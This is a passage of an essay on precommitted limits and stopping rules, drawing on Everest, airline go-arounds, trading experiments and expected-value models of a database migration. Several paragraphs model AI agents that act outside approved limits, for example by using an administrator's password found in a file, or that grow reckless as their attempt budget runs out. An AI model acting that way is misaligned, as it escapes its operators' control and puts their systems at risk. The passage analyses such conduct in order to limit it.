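Completion also seems to affect what people tell others. *The Consequences of Completion* (Jensen and colleagues, 2011) reports three studies linking a project's level of completion with decision-makers' willingness to conceal negative information about it. According to a blog post on the research, *Your project teams may be hiding problems and negative information* (2011), 81% of students were likely to hide problems when a project was 90% complete, compared with 37.5% when it was 10% complete. Those figures are secondhand,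 and students with an imaginary project have no colleagues who might find out. But if the pattern holds at work, a manager who relies on the team's own reports would hear the least about problems just before the irreversible step.

### When the goal becomes part of the person

Kayes offers a different explanation in *Destructive Goal Pursuit* (2006), a study of the 1996 Everest disaster. In Kayes's account, the guides Rob Hall and Scott Fischer identified so closely with reaching the summit that they made risky decisions to get there. Abandoning the goal would have meant giving up part of their self-image. Ordóñez and colleagues list Kayes's warning signs in a leader, including defining the goal narrowly, linking it with destiny, using it to justify doing whatever is necessary, and trying to save face under public expectations.

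Kayes's account, unlike sunk cost, can explain why two guides who have spent the same money and are equally close to the top might act differently. The one whose reputation depends on the summit has more to lose by turning back. But the evidence is one disaster, which Kayes interpreted knowing how it ended, and many leaders who return safely also talk about destiny and have to satisfy sponsors. Ordóñez and colleagues attribute all eight deaths to the two guides' decisions, although three of the dead were Indian climbers on a separate expedition on the other side of the mountain. Kayes's hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing leaders who turned back with those who did not.

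### Stuck between attraction and fear

In the 1940s, the psychologist Neal Miller studied rats that both wanted and feared the same place. Hungry rats learned to run along an alley to food and then received a shock when they reached it. On later runs, they tended to go part of the way and stop. Miller explained this by assuming that attraction and fear both grow as the goal gets nearer, that fear grows faster, and that the animal follows whichever is stronger. Judson Brown (1948) tested the first two assumptions by measuring how hard rats pulled on a cord. Rats pulled somewhat harder toward food when close to it. Rats that feared a shock pulled very hard to get away when close to where they expected it and hardly at all when far away.

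Suppose that at distance d from the goal, attraction is 10 − d and fear is 14 − 3d. The two are equal at d = 2. The last column shows what happens if attraction rises to 14 − d.

| Distance | Attraction (10 − d) | Fear (14 − 3d) | Net pull toward the goal | Net pull if attraction is 14 − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | +4 | +8 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | +2 | +6 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +4 |
| 1 | 9 | 11 | −2 | +2 |
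| 0 | 10 | 14 | −4 | 0 |

In the original case, the person moves forward from a distance of 4 or 3 and backs away from 1, so they stop at 2. Stronger attraction brings them to the goal, but their fear rises from 8 at a distance of 2 to 14 at the goal. Reducing fear to 10 − 3d would also bring them to the goal, with a fear of only 10. Encouraging a frightened person can therefore get them to the goal but make the experience worse, while removing some of the danger gets them there with less fear.

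With the slopes exchanged, the same model describes summit fever. If attraction is 14 − 3d and fear is 10 − d, they still cross at 2, but fear is now stronger farther away and attraction is stronger closer in. A person at 3 stays back, while a person who has already reached 1 goes all the way. On this view, people who press on and people who freeze could feel the same two forces and differ only in which one rises faster. Attraction might rise steeply at the end because, under the value formula for goals, the last step is worth the most.

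Epstein and Fenz tested the model in *Steepness of Approach and Avoidance Gradients in Humans as a Function of Experience* (1965) by asking parachutists to rate their wish to go ahead and their wish to avoid the jump at a series of moments, from the night before until after the landing. Novices' fear rose until just before the jump, peaking around the signal to get ready. Experienced jumpers were most afraid on the morning of the jump and grew calmer as it approached. Fenz and Epstein later found a broadly similar difference in heart rate, breathing and skin conductance.

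The novices fit Miller's assumption that fear grows near the goal, but the experienced jumpers do not. With practice, people seem to deal with their fear early, so a model with a fixed slope may describe only beginners. The ratings also can't show directly that fear rises faster than attraction, because nobody knows whether a point on one scale equals a point on the other. The studies trace the fear that might make someone freeze in an aircraft doorway, but their participants jumped, so they contain little evidence about people who froze.

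Research on emergency commanders addresses freezing more directly. Alison and colleagues call it decision inertia, when people keep deliberating although they should choose and more thought is unlikely to help. In *Decision inertia* (2015), they observed emergency services handling a simulated plane crash over a city. Commanders often had to pick the least bad option, and they were more likely to stall when a task had no deadline and involved several agencies. In *Redundant Deliberation About Negative Consequences* (2017), Power and Alison interviewed commanders, who described going back and forth between the harm that acting might cause and the harm of doing nothing.

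This resembles the conflict Miller described, but it doesn't test his model, because nobody measured the commanders' distance from a goal and a commander fears the consequences of both choices. Some waiting is also reasonable, since more information may arrive. An observer who knows the exercise's script can be too quick to call a delay useless.

### What a fixed limit should do

If the summit remains the goal and falling short feels like a loss, climbers will find a turnaround time hardest to obey just when it applies, because the last step matters most to them. They may also hurry to beat it. A party half an hour from the top at 1:40 p.m. could take more risk to arrive by a 2 p.m. turnaround time than it would have taken without one. Making the goal a safe return by dark should work better, because turning back would count as progress.

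The work on sunk cost gives a reason to set the limit before anyone has invested in the task, though later investment could still tempt people to break it. It also suggests that whoever has invested shouldn't estimate the chance of success. If closeness to completion influences people more than sunk cost does, a limit that takes effect when the task is 90% complete will meet more resistance than the same limit at 50%, however much they have invested. The findings on concealment imply that someone outside the team should be able to observe the trigger. If Kayes is right, announcing a limit is not enough, because a leader whose identity depends on reaching the summit will find reasons to move it.

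In Miller's model, a penalty for crossing a limit adds fear, which can affect the wrong person. If it adds 2 to fear at every distance, the person who froze at a distance of 2 now freezes at 3, although they were never going to reach the goal. With the slopes exchanged, so that desire rises faster than fear as the goal nears, the point where the two are equal moves from 2 to 1, and someone already half a unit from the goal still goes on. A limit that physically prevents the last step would stop this person whatever they felt.

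Someone who freezes needs a different kind of rule. Suppose the engineer supervising the database migration finds a discrepancy during draining and can't decide whether to finish the switch or reopen the old database. A rule to pause would leave the engineer stuck. The research on decision inertia suggests adding a deadline and a default, such as reopening the old database if the engineer hasn't decided within ten minutes.

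## When is it right to continue near the end?

Continuing near a goal is sometimes right. Someone with one dangerous step left faces less total danger than someone with forty, so they can reasonably accept more risk on that step. To an observer, this can look like summit fever or the sunk-cost effect, but a short calculation helps tell them apart.

### The same risk over fewer steps

Suppose the company in the database example values a finished migration at 100 and a safe stop at 20, and counts serious harm, such as losing customers' records, as −1,000. If p is the chance of finishing without harm, continuing to the end is worth

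100p − 1,000(1 − p)

This exceeds 20 only if p exceeds 1,020/1,100, or 92.7%. The company can therefore accept a total risk of up to 7.3% over the remaining steps. If each of n remaining steps carries the same hazard h, the chance of getting through them all is (1 − h)^n, so the largest acceptable hazard per step rises as n falls.

| Steps left | Largest acceptable hazard per step |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.19% |
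| 10 | 0.75% |
| 4 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 7.3% |

An agent that refuses a hazard of 1% per step with 40 steps left but accepts it with four left is consistent, because the total risk it will accept has not changed. Having only one step left can be a good reason to continue, but having finished 39 steps is not, because the number of finished steps doesn't appear in the formula.

Sun, Hu and Ye (2025) proved something similar for machines in *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*, which examines when a machine with unreliable warning signals should abandon a mission. Their example is a drone that inspects power lines 25 minutes' flight from its base. Under their assumptions, there can be a time after which aborting is never the best choice, even if the drone is probably defective. One minute before the inspection ends, the drone has to fly 25 minutes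 home whether or not it aborts, so aborting would spare it one minute of exposure and lose the whole mission.

They also found that in the middle of a mission it can be best to abort only when the drone's condition is neither good nor very bad. A drone that is about to fail will probably crash on the way home, so aborting gives up the mission without saving the drone. This middle stage disappears if stopping takes no time. Stopping is nearly instant while the agent is still copying records, but not during draining.

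### Where the reasoning fails

In the table, every step is equally dangerous and a safe stop is always worth 20. Both assumptions can be false for a database migration.

Suppose the final deletion has a hazard of 10%. Continuing is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10, so the agent should stop after 39 of its 40 steps. The result about drones doesn't apply here, because Sun and colleagues assume that the danger comes from the drone's condition, not from what it does next. The last minute of an inspection is no more dangerous in itself than the minutes before it.

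The value of stopping can also change during the night. A value of 20 is reasonable if stopping means the company must start again another day. Just before the deletion, staff may already be working in the new database with the old copy as a backup. If stopping there is worth 95, the acceptable hazard of the deletion falls from 7.3% to about 0.45%. During draining, when nobody can save anything, stopping might be worth −200, and the company should accept a total risk of up to 27% to finish. A single threshold for the whole night would be too strict during draining or too lax at the deletion.

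These figures also depend on how bad the harm is. If losing the records costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, the acceptable total risk falls from 7.3% to 0.8%. A company that knows the cost only to within a factor of ten can't set the threshold precisely, but it can still see that a 10% hazard is too high.

The hazard is hard to estimate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that agents might fail at a constant rate for each minute that a task would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

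That paper objects that data from many different tasks can't show that individual tasks become safer as they proceed. Suppose half of all tasks carry a hazard of 1% per step and half carry 10%. The average hazard falls from 5.5% at the first step to about 2.2% after 20 steps because most of the dangerous tasks have already failed, even though no task has become safer. An agent that has had no trouble for 20 steps has some evidence that it is on one of the safer tasks, but this is poor evidence about the risk of a deletion it hasn't yet tried.

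*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with success falling faster than a constant failure rate predicts. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks, which implies about 33% for tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2% of those. The average for all ten models doesn't fit this pattern well. It fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, whereas a constant failure rate would predict roughly a third. All these studies count failures to complete a task, most of which do no serious harm, so their results should not be used to estimate the hazard of a deletion.

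### Deciding now or later

An agent might plan to do the first 39 steps and decide about the deletion when it gets there. Backward induction, which means solving the last decision first and working back, can test whether this is worthwhile. Let V(n) be the value of the best plan with n steps left, and h(n) the hazard of the next step. Then V(0) is 100, and

V(n) = the larger of 20 and (1 − h(n)) × V(n − 1) − 1,000 × h(n)

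With a 10% hazard at the deletion, continuing is worth −10, so the agent should stop and V(1) is 20. If the step before has a 1% hazard, taking it is worth 0.99 × 20 − 10, or 9.8, which is less than the 20 from stopping. The agent should also stop before any earlier step that has a hazard, because it would be risking harm to reach a point where it will stop anyway.

If the agent knows all the hazards and stopping is worth the same at every step, it should either stop now or continue to the end. It gains nothing by waiting to decide. If starting was right, continuing is right at every later step too, so an agent that stops halfway without learning anything new was wrong either to start or to stop.

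This changes if the agent can get new information before the risky step. Suppose the 10% hazard exists because the new database is missing records on one night in ten, and the agent can compare the two databases before deleting anything. If the comparison always detects missing records, the position just before the comparison is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20, or 92. The earlier steps are then well worth doing if they are fairly safe.

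An imperfect check can be enough to justify continuing. If it catches 80% of the bad copies and raises no false alarms, the chance that a copy that passes is bad is 2.2%, and the agent should go ahead. If it catches only 20%, that chance is 8.2%, and the agent should stop even if the copy passes. With these values, a check that catches less than about 30% of bad copies is useless because no result would change the decision.

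Before the night begins, the company can adopt a policy of deleting the old copy if the comparison finds nothing missing and stopping otherwise. Sun and colleagues likewise compute their whole policy before the drone takes off, even though it responds to signals during the flight. A decision can therefore depend on new information and still be precommitted, as long as someone foresaw what the information might be.

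### Completion, stopping and going out of bounds

So far the agent has moved through a known list of steps. Often it is stuck instead, and tries one thing after another until something works. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models this case. Each attempt can end the run in one of three ways:

- The agent completes the task as approved, with probability s.
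- It stops safely, by declaring the task impossible or escalating to a person, with probability g.
- It does something outside its approved limits that takes effect, with probability e. For example, it might use an administrator's password that it found in a file.

If none of these happens, the agent tries again until it has used up its budget of K attempts. Write h for the sum s + g + e. An out-of-scope action can happen at attempt t only if the run has survived the t − 1 attempts before it, which has probability (1 − h)^(t − 1). Adding up e(1 − h)^(t − 1) over all K attempts gives the cumulative risk:

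F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

With no limit on attempts, the risk approaches e/h, the share of endings that are out of scope. If the company will tolerate a risk of at most ε, and ε is less than e/h, the largest safe budget is

K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

Suppose s is 5%, g is 2% and e is 1%, so h is 8%, and the company will tolerate a 5% risk. The formula gives ln(0.6)/ln(0.92), or 6.1, so the limit is six attempts. The risk is 4.9% after six attempts and 5.5% after seven.

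If the task can't be completed, s is zero. The run can then end in only two ways, and the long-run risk rises from 12.5% to 33%.

| Attempts allowed | Risk if the agent can complete the task | Risk if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 10.1% | 15.2% |
| 40 | 12.1% | 23.5% |
| No limit | 12.5% | 33.3% |

A short budget therefore protects the company almost as well when the task is impossible as when it is possible, which is useful because nobody may know whether the task can be done. In six of the 22 incidents Bouke audited, the agent could not have completed its task within its approved limits.

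The short budget of six attempts also lowers the agent's chance of completing a feasible task to about 25%, from 62.5% with no limit. The model finds the largest budget that meets a tolerance, but doesn't assess whether the attempts are worth making. If an out-of-scope action did as much harm as losing the database, even one attempt would be worse than stopping at once, given the values used above. The attempt would be worth 13.8, counting a safe stop afterward if nothing happened, compared with 20 for stopping at once.

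Bouke also splits e into two factors, the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and the chance that its surroundings let the action take effect. Training and instructions mainly change the first, while permissions and isolation mainly change the second. Halving either one halves e. For an impossible task with no limit on attempts, either halving e or doubling g, the agent's tendency to stop safely, reduces the long-run risk from 33% to 20%. Over six attempts, however, halving e reduces the risk from 5.6% to 2.8%, while doubling g only reduces it to 5.3%, because safe stopping takes time to have an effect.

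The formulas assume that the hazards stay constant. If the agent knows its budget and becomes reckless as the budget runs out, six attempts may be too many. For example, if e rises from 1% to 3% for the last two attempts, the risk over six is 7.6%, well above the tolerance. Bouke points out that, for this reason, hazards measured under one budget may not hold under another, so a company that changes the limit should measure them again.

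Running many agents also raises the chance that at least one goes out of bounds. If ten agents work independently and each has a 4.9% risk, that chance is about 40%. Agents that share a model and a network are unlikely to be independent, and Bouke's limits for that case range from 4.9%, if they all fail together, to 49%, if no two fail together.

### When to bind oneself in advance

A calculation made before the task can be repeated later with better information, so it isn't obvious why anyone should be held to the earlier answer. Someone free to decide later can still follow the old plan if it looks best. Fischer, writing about monetary policy in 1988, noted that this argument had weakened the general case for rules until 1977. There are three main replies.

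The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that people can abandon a plan even when everything has turned out as they expected. They give less weight to outcomes further in the future, and those outcomes get closer as time passes.

Suppose a manager gives full weight to whatever happens today and half weight to anything later. A week before the migration, finishing, stopping and losing records are all in the future, so the manager halves all three and still accepts a risk of up to 7.3%. On the night of the migration, finishing and stopping count in full. Customers won't notice missing records until the following week, so that harm still counts half, as −500. The manager now accepts a risk of up to 13.3% and approves the deletion, whose 10% risk they would have refused a week earlier.

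Strotz proved that plans stay consistent only if each extra unit of delay reduces an outcome's weight by the same proportion. People who discount delay differently can precommit, by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it, or they can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. A manager who can't resist approving the deletion could precommit by taking away the agent's permission to delete, or could plan the job without the deletion.

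The second reply concerns impaired judgment. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) lists states in which people may be right to distrust their later decisions. They may be drowsy and unable to picture the consequences, overexcited by success or relief, or captivated by a puzzle or a piece of equipment they can't quite fix. An engineer at 4 a.m. with one error message left could be in all of these states. *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* collects Schelling's remedies, which include giving someone else the authority, removing the temptation and submitting to surveillance.

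But the person who sets the limit isn't impartial either. Schelling notes that he writes about getting out of bed only when he is awake, so his writing leaves out the view of the self that would rather stay in bed. Likewise, a planner in a comfortable office may underestimate how much a false stop burdens the people who have to deal with it.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the third reply, which doesn't assume that the decision-maker is biased or impaired. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but would protect any that were already there. People foresee this and build, and the government then has to pay for dams. Each of its decisions is the best one available at the time, but it would have done better with a firm rule, which would have changed what people did beforehand.

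This argument works only when someone else anticipates the decision. It applies in a company, where staff respond to the company's habits, but not to a climber's turnaround policy, which has no effect on the mountain. If staff know that the on-call engineer always waives the rule when 39 of 40 steps are done, they have less reason to pay for a backup or test the new database properly. Without those precautions, granting the waiver may be the better choice by the time they ask for it.

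The case against a binding limit is that it may be wrong. Strotz thought people precommit less often than his theory suggests because they are unsure what they will want or what opportunities they will have, and will give something up to keep their options open. His model mostly leaves out this uncertainty, so it understates the harm a binding rule can do.

In the manager's example, suppose the deletion has a 1% hazard on some nights and a 12% hazard on others, and the manager can tell which kind of night it is. The manager approves it on both, because even 12% is below 13.3%. The table compares the average value to the company, with harm counted in full, under a rigid rule, the manager's decision and a rule that depends on the hazard.

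| Policy | Half the nights are 1% nights | A quarter are |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete on the night | 20 | 20 |
| Let the manager decide | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Delete only on 1% nights | 54.5 | 37.3 |

The rigid rule beats the biased manager only if fewer than about 43% of nights are safe. The conditional rule beats both. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* similarly distinguishes rules for governments that require the same action in all circumstances from those that set different responses for different circumstances.

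A conditional rule still needs a good trigger. In simulations of the drone, Sun and colleagues compared their policy with a simpler one that aborts after a set number of warnings. Even with the best number, the simpler rule cost about 5% more in one setting and 16% more in another. A company might accept these modest losses for a rule that everyone can understand and check. Sun and colleagues also knew exactly how their simulated drone failed, and nobody has that knowledge about an AI agent.

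A conditional rule can't cover situations that nobody foresaw. If the old database's disk begins to fail during draining, a rule to reopen the database whenever something looks wrong would do harm. Schelling raises the same problem for personal vows. Someone who has arranged to pay a penalty for smoking may learn that they are terminally ill and might as well smoke. They need a way out that they can't use every time they want a cigarette.

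Schelling notes that legislatures and marriage laws deal with impulsive decisions partly by imposing delays. The company could do the same by allowing a waiver for the deletion only if the manager still wants it the next morning. This delay would cause few problems because deleting the old copy can wait, but it would not work during draining, when waiting does harm.

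## Do limits fixed in advance change what people do?

A limit set in advance is useful only if people keep to it. Climbers, airline pilots and investors set such limits and often break them. The best evidence comes from airlines, which record what happens on each flight, and from experiments with money, in which researchers can change how a limit works and see how people respond.

### Everest, May 1996

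On 10 May 1996, Rob Hall and Scott Fischer each led a commercial team toward the summit of Everest, with 14 clients in total by Outside magazine's count. *Teaching Business Leadership Using Non-Business Case Studies* (Roberto, 2005) describes the schedule. Climbers leave a camp at 7,900 m and climb through the night, hoping to reach the top by midday and get back to their tents before sunset. The round trip takes about 18 hours, so anyone who falls behind has to come down in the dark.

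Fischer's "two o'clock rule" required anyone who clearly couldn't reach the top by 2 p.m. to turn back, and the guides were to order them down if they didn't. Hall repeatedly lectured clients about keeping to a turnaround time however close they were to the summit. Roberto treats 2 p.m. as the limit for both teams, but Jon Krakauer, a journalist who climbed with Hall, wrote in *Into Thin Air* (1997) that Hall had mentioned both 1 p.m. and 2 p.m. and never told the team which one applied.

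Three of Hall's clients, Stuart Hutchison, John Taske and Lou Kasischke, turned back late in the morning because a slow queue would make them too late, and they survived. Roberto writes that nearly all the team members, including both leaders, reached the summit after 2 p.m., although Krakauer's account puts several climbers, including himself, there earlier. A blizzard caught the teams on the way down. Hall and Fischer died, along with Andy Harris, one of Hall's guides, and Hall's clients Doug Hansen and Yasuko Namba.

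Both leaders had expected climbers to find it hard to turn back near the top. Hall had told the team that he would tolerate no dissent on the mountain, so that he could make resisting clients turn back. When Hall ran late, nobody challenged him. Neil Beidleman, a guide on Fischer's team, had serious doubts about climbing so late but saw himself as the third-ranking guide and kept quiet. The leaders could in effect waive the limit by continuing to climb.

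Survivors and other climbers still disagree about the causes. Krakauer stressed that Everest will always be dangerous, while others blame the leaders' decisions. Krakauer also criticized Anatoli Boukreev, another of Fischer's guides, for descending ahead of the clients, and Boukreev defended the decision. That dispute is mostly about the descent rather than the turnaround time.

The limit seems to have helped three people turn back, but it didn't stop the two men who had argued for it. One disaster can't show how often turnaround times work. Finding out would require comparing similar parties with and without a turnaround time, which the studies of Everest deaths don't do.

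### Landings that pilots should abandon

Airlines have a similar rule for landings. An approach is stable if the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. If the approach is unstable below a certain height, airline policy usually requires the crew to go around, abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again.

Crews rarely abandon an unstable approach. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around. That is about 12 of the 400 unstable approaches in every 10,000.

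*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) suggests that the true figure may be even lower than 3%, because many airlines' monitoring programs report an approach only if the crew exceeded more than one limit, while most policies require a go-around after one. But a couple of airlines told the project privately that their compliance was close to 100%. If that is true, pilots can follow such a rule.

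Going around more often could prevent many accidents, but estimates of how many vary. Blajev and Curtis estimate that it could prevent up to 54% of all accidents. They take a finding that a go-around could have avoided 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, and apply it to all approach and landing accidents, which are about 65% of the total. Excursions alone are about a third of accidents, so if the 83% holds only for them, the estimate drops to about 27%. Smith (2013), in *Failure to Mitigate*, estimates that go-around policies that worked half the time would cut the accident rate by 10% to 18%.

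### Why crews continue

Blajev and Curtis base their explanation largely on a survey in which 2,340 pilots described their most recent unstable approach in detail. Some pilots had gone around from one unstable approach and continued another in the past five years, so the researchers randomly chose which kind each of these pilots should describe.

Among these pilots, those who described continuing an approach gave its risk an average rating of 2.4 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.2 for those who described a go-around. The two groups were about equally confident that they could fly a go-around well. Across the whole survey, 56% of pilots who described a go-around recalled someone prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those who had continued.

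The researchers think that the pilots who continued were less aware of the danger. This may be partly right, but the approaches also differed. Pilots who had gone around were more likely to report poor visibility (19%, compared with 10%), wind shear (20% and 13%) and a contaminated runway, such as a wet or icy one (12% and 6%), so they may have seen more risk because there was more. Pilots who had continued may also have remembered the approach as less dangerous because they landed safely, though they were much more likely to say that they had made the wrong choice.

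Many pilots also disagree with the limits. Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013), in *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*, asked 1,754 of the pilots when they would go around if they followed only their own judgment. More than 80% would not have gone around for flying 10 knots too fast at 1,000 feet, and nearly 20% would not have done so even at 50 feet. They were stricter about being off the correct path. Between 30% and 40% would have tolerated a deviation beyond the official limit at 1,000 feet, but only 10% at 500 feet.

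These answers could be excuses from people who regularly break the rule. Still, there is good reason to doubt a limit that requires a go-around for any instability, because going around is also risky. About one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits or running low on fuel. The maneuver is also unfamiliar, since a short-haul pilot may make one or two go-arounds a year and a long-haul pilot one every two or three years.

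If crews had gone around on all 388 of the approaches they continued, the one-in-ten rate would mean about 39 more potentially hazardous outcomes. This is a rough upper estimate, since crews may be more likely to report go-arounds that go badly, and they would probably improve with practice. In flight data from more than 1,500 go-arounds, crews flew too fast for their flap setting, one kind of exceedance, in only 2% to 3% of cases. Some of the 388 crews may still have been right to land. Blajev and Curtis did not sort the approaches by how dangerous they were, and they say more research is needed to find the point at which continuing becomes riskier than going around. So the 3% figure measures how often pilots obey the rule, but not how many of the other 97% were false continues.

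Managers do little to enforce the policy. Of 128 managers in a second survey, only 54 would estimate their company's compliance. Their average estimate was 34%, about ten times the industry's actual rate. More than a third disagreed that they debrief every crew that breaks the policy. Fewer than half of the pilots who described continuing an unstable approach said their company reprimands pilots for doing so. The managers who answered may have been unusually interested in the problem, because most of those who opened the survey didn't finish it.

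### A later limit and a louder warning

Blajev and Curtis propose moving the point at which a go-around becomes compulsory. The Foundation's earlier guidance required crews to go around if they were not stable by 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. The proposed guidance sets three heights that apply in all weather.

| Height above the ground | What the crew should have done | If they have not |
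|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Set the wheels and flaps for landing | Continue only if the aircraft can be fully stable by 500 feet |
| 500 feet | Made the aircraft fully stable | Continue only if it can be stable by 300 feet |
| 300 feet and below | Kept the aircraft fully stable | Go around without hesitation |

They checked the lowest height by working out how far an aircraft could sink before it began to climb. In their extreme case, it is descending at 1,500 feet per minute with its engines idling. US rules allow up to eight seconds for the engines to produce enough power to climb, so the aircraft could lose

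1,500 / 60 × 8 = 200 feet

A crew that acts at 300 feet would still have 100 feet to spare. Choosing a trigger this way is useful because it starts from the time needed to escape. The same reasoning would apply to a database migration. If reopening the old database takes 20 minutes and staff start work at 8 a.m., a rule that triggers at 7:50 is too late.

The new heights would raise compliance even if no pilot behaved differently, because some approaches that break the old rule would satisfy the new one. Smith and colleagues had warned that lowering the decision height without making crews more alert could increase the risk. The project's reviewers recommended a trial before the Foundation adopted the change.

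Blajev and Curtis would also let crews adjust some limits in advance. For example, an airline might require a go-around if the aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway, the crew could agree before descending to allow ten seconds. The limit would then fit the conditions, and the crew wouldn't have to renegotiate it in the last few seconds.

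Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts, which they say could be the most effective single measure. One Honeywell system gives spoken warnings from 450 feet and ends with "Unstable, Unstable" at 300 feet. An alert saves a junior pilot from having to challenge a captain, and it can be repeated until the crew fixes the problem. These advantages are plausible, but Blajev and Curtis don't compare compliance with and without alerts. Honeywell and Airbus, which both make such systems, were among the project's supporters.

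An alert still leaves the decision to the crew. Experiments on investing suggest that this may be a serious weakness.

### Planning to quit while losing

Barberis (2012) modeled gamblers who plan to stop when they are losing but then carry on. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) tests the model's predictions.

A simple game shows why someone might make such a plan. Suppose a gambler can bet $1 on a fair coin up to three times. The table compares a plan to quit as soon as they are behind with a habit of quitting as soon as they are ahead.

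| Final result | Quit when behind | Quit when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Win $3 | 1 in 8 | Never |
| Win $1 | 2 in 8 | 5 in 8 |
| Lose $1 | 5 in 8 | 2 in 8 |
| Lose $3 | Never | 1 in 8 |

A plan to quit when behind averages out at zero, but it gives a small chance of a big win and caps the loss at $1. In Barberis's model, people give too much weight to small chances, so this plan can lead them to start a game they would refuse if it had only one bet.

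Gamblers who plan to quit when behind and keep playing when ahead do the opposite, because their preferences change once they have lost. As with the value formula for goals, someone who is behind will take a fair bet that they would turn down when ahead.

Heimer and colleagues found this pattern among 187,521 customers of an online broker, who mostly traded currencies. The broker required a loss limit and a gain limit on each trade, and its software closed the trade when the price reached either. Traders could move the limits at any time before then. The largest group, 46%, usually set the loss limit closer to the starting price than the gain limit, so they planned to accept only small losses.

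The traders most often responded to a losing trade by moving the loss limit further away, and to a winning trade by selling before it reached the gain limit. After adjusting for borrowed money, the median trade opened with a gain limit about 4 percentage points wider than its loss limit, but by the time it closed, the loss limit was about 5.5 points wider than the gain limit.

News alone doesn't explain why losses and gains had such different effects, though some of these changes could have been sensible responses to it. Half the trades lasted less than 3.6 hours, which left little time for news. The traders also closed 46% of trades without moving either limit, so they often kept to at least that part of their plans.

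In the experiments, people could make a series of fair bets for small sums. One group had to set loss and gain limits that they couldn't change later. More than 80% of their plans had them stopping sooner after losses than after gains, whereas people who decided as they went along tended to do the reverse. Another group's limits were only advisory, and most people broke them, behaving much like people who had set none.

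People with advisory limits were just as willing to start betting as people with binding limits, who were more willing than people who couldn't commit themselves. A limit that people can ignore may therefore encourage them to take a risk they would otherwise have refused, and then fail to protect them. A company could make the same mistake if it approved a dangerous migration because of a stopping rule that the manager could waive during the migration.

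The original plan wasn't necessarily wiser than the later choice. The bets were fair, so neither made more money on average, and people liked the plan partly because they overrated a small chance of a large win. Heimer and colleagues acknowledge that both choices may be biased. After a further study, they concluded that the plans were a better guide to what people wanted. Still, the experiments are stronger evidence that people depart from their plans than that they are wrong to do so.

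### Automatic sales and reminders

Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2016), in *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect*, tested whether it matters who carries out the plan. The disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell assets that have risen in value more readily than assets that have fallen. In the experiment, 72 people, mostly students, traded six imaginary assets over about 30 rounds. Each round, an asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each asset had its own fixed chance of rising, between 40% and 60%, which participants didn't know.

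In this market, a run of losses was evidence that an asset was one of the bad ones, so holding on to losers was usually a mistake. The participants traded under one of three arrangements:

- They bought and sold by hand, with no limits.
- They set an upper and a lower price for each asset, and the computer sold it when the price reached either.
- They set the same two prices, but the computer only told them when the price had reached one, and they decided whether to sell.

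People with automatic sales sold a significantly larger share of their losing assets than people with no limits. The share of winning assets they sold did not change significantly. The reminders made no significant difference, although the people who received them had also chosen their prices in advance.

The automatic limits weren't strictly binding. Participants could change them in every round, or set them so far away that the price would never reach them. After a sale, they could immediately buy the asset back at the same price without a fee. An earlier experiment by Weber and Camerer (1998) had a similar result. A computer sold everything at the start of each round, and participants could buy it all back, but they generally didn't buy back the losers. People who wouldn't choose to sell at a loss often let the sale stand once it had happened.

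With only 72 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from reminders. The reminder group also took part in a separate session. A reminder of a price you chose yourself also differs from a cockpit alert, which both pilots hear and which may draw their attention to something they had missed. The result is a reason to test cockpit alerts before relying on them, but it doesn't show that they fail.

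The broker's traders also had limits that triggered automatic sales, but they often moved those limits. This doesn't contradict the experiment, because Heimer and colleagues compared the traders with their own plans, not with traders who had no limits. Automatic limits could have reduced the traders' losses even if the limits held much less often than the traders intended.

### What makes a limit hold

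Automatic execution has the best evidence behind it, because Fischbacher and colleagues compared automatic sales with reminders and changed little else. It works partly because an investor with an automatic order obeys the limit by doing nothing, whereas a climber at 2 p.m. has to do something unpleasant to obey it. The protection weakens if the investor can move the limit while losing money, as the broker's customers did.

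A clear trigger helps, but it isn't enough to make people stop. Hall's clients may not have known which turnaround time applied to them, and people can't easily hold a leader to a limit that nobody has stated. Pilots have precise limits for speed, path and rate of descent, and instruments to measure them, yet nearly all who exceed the limits go ahead and land. Clarity matters more when software has to act, because software can compare a speed with a number but can't apply an instruction to turn back when it seems too late.

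The threshold also has to be credible. Pilots who think a limit is too strict have a reason to ignore it, and each safe landing afterward seems to confirm their view. The survey can't show how much this matters, because breaking a rule may also lead pilots to think less of it. A trial of the new heights could help if it measured how often crews still continued in conditions that both the old and new rules prohibit.

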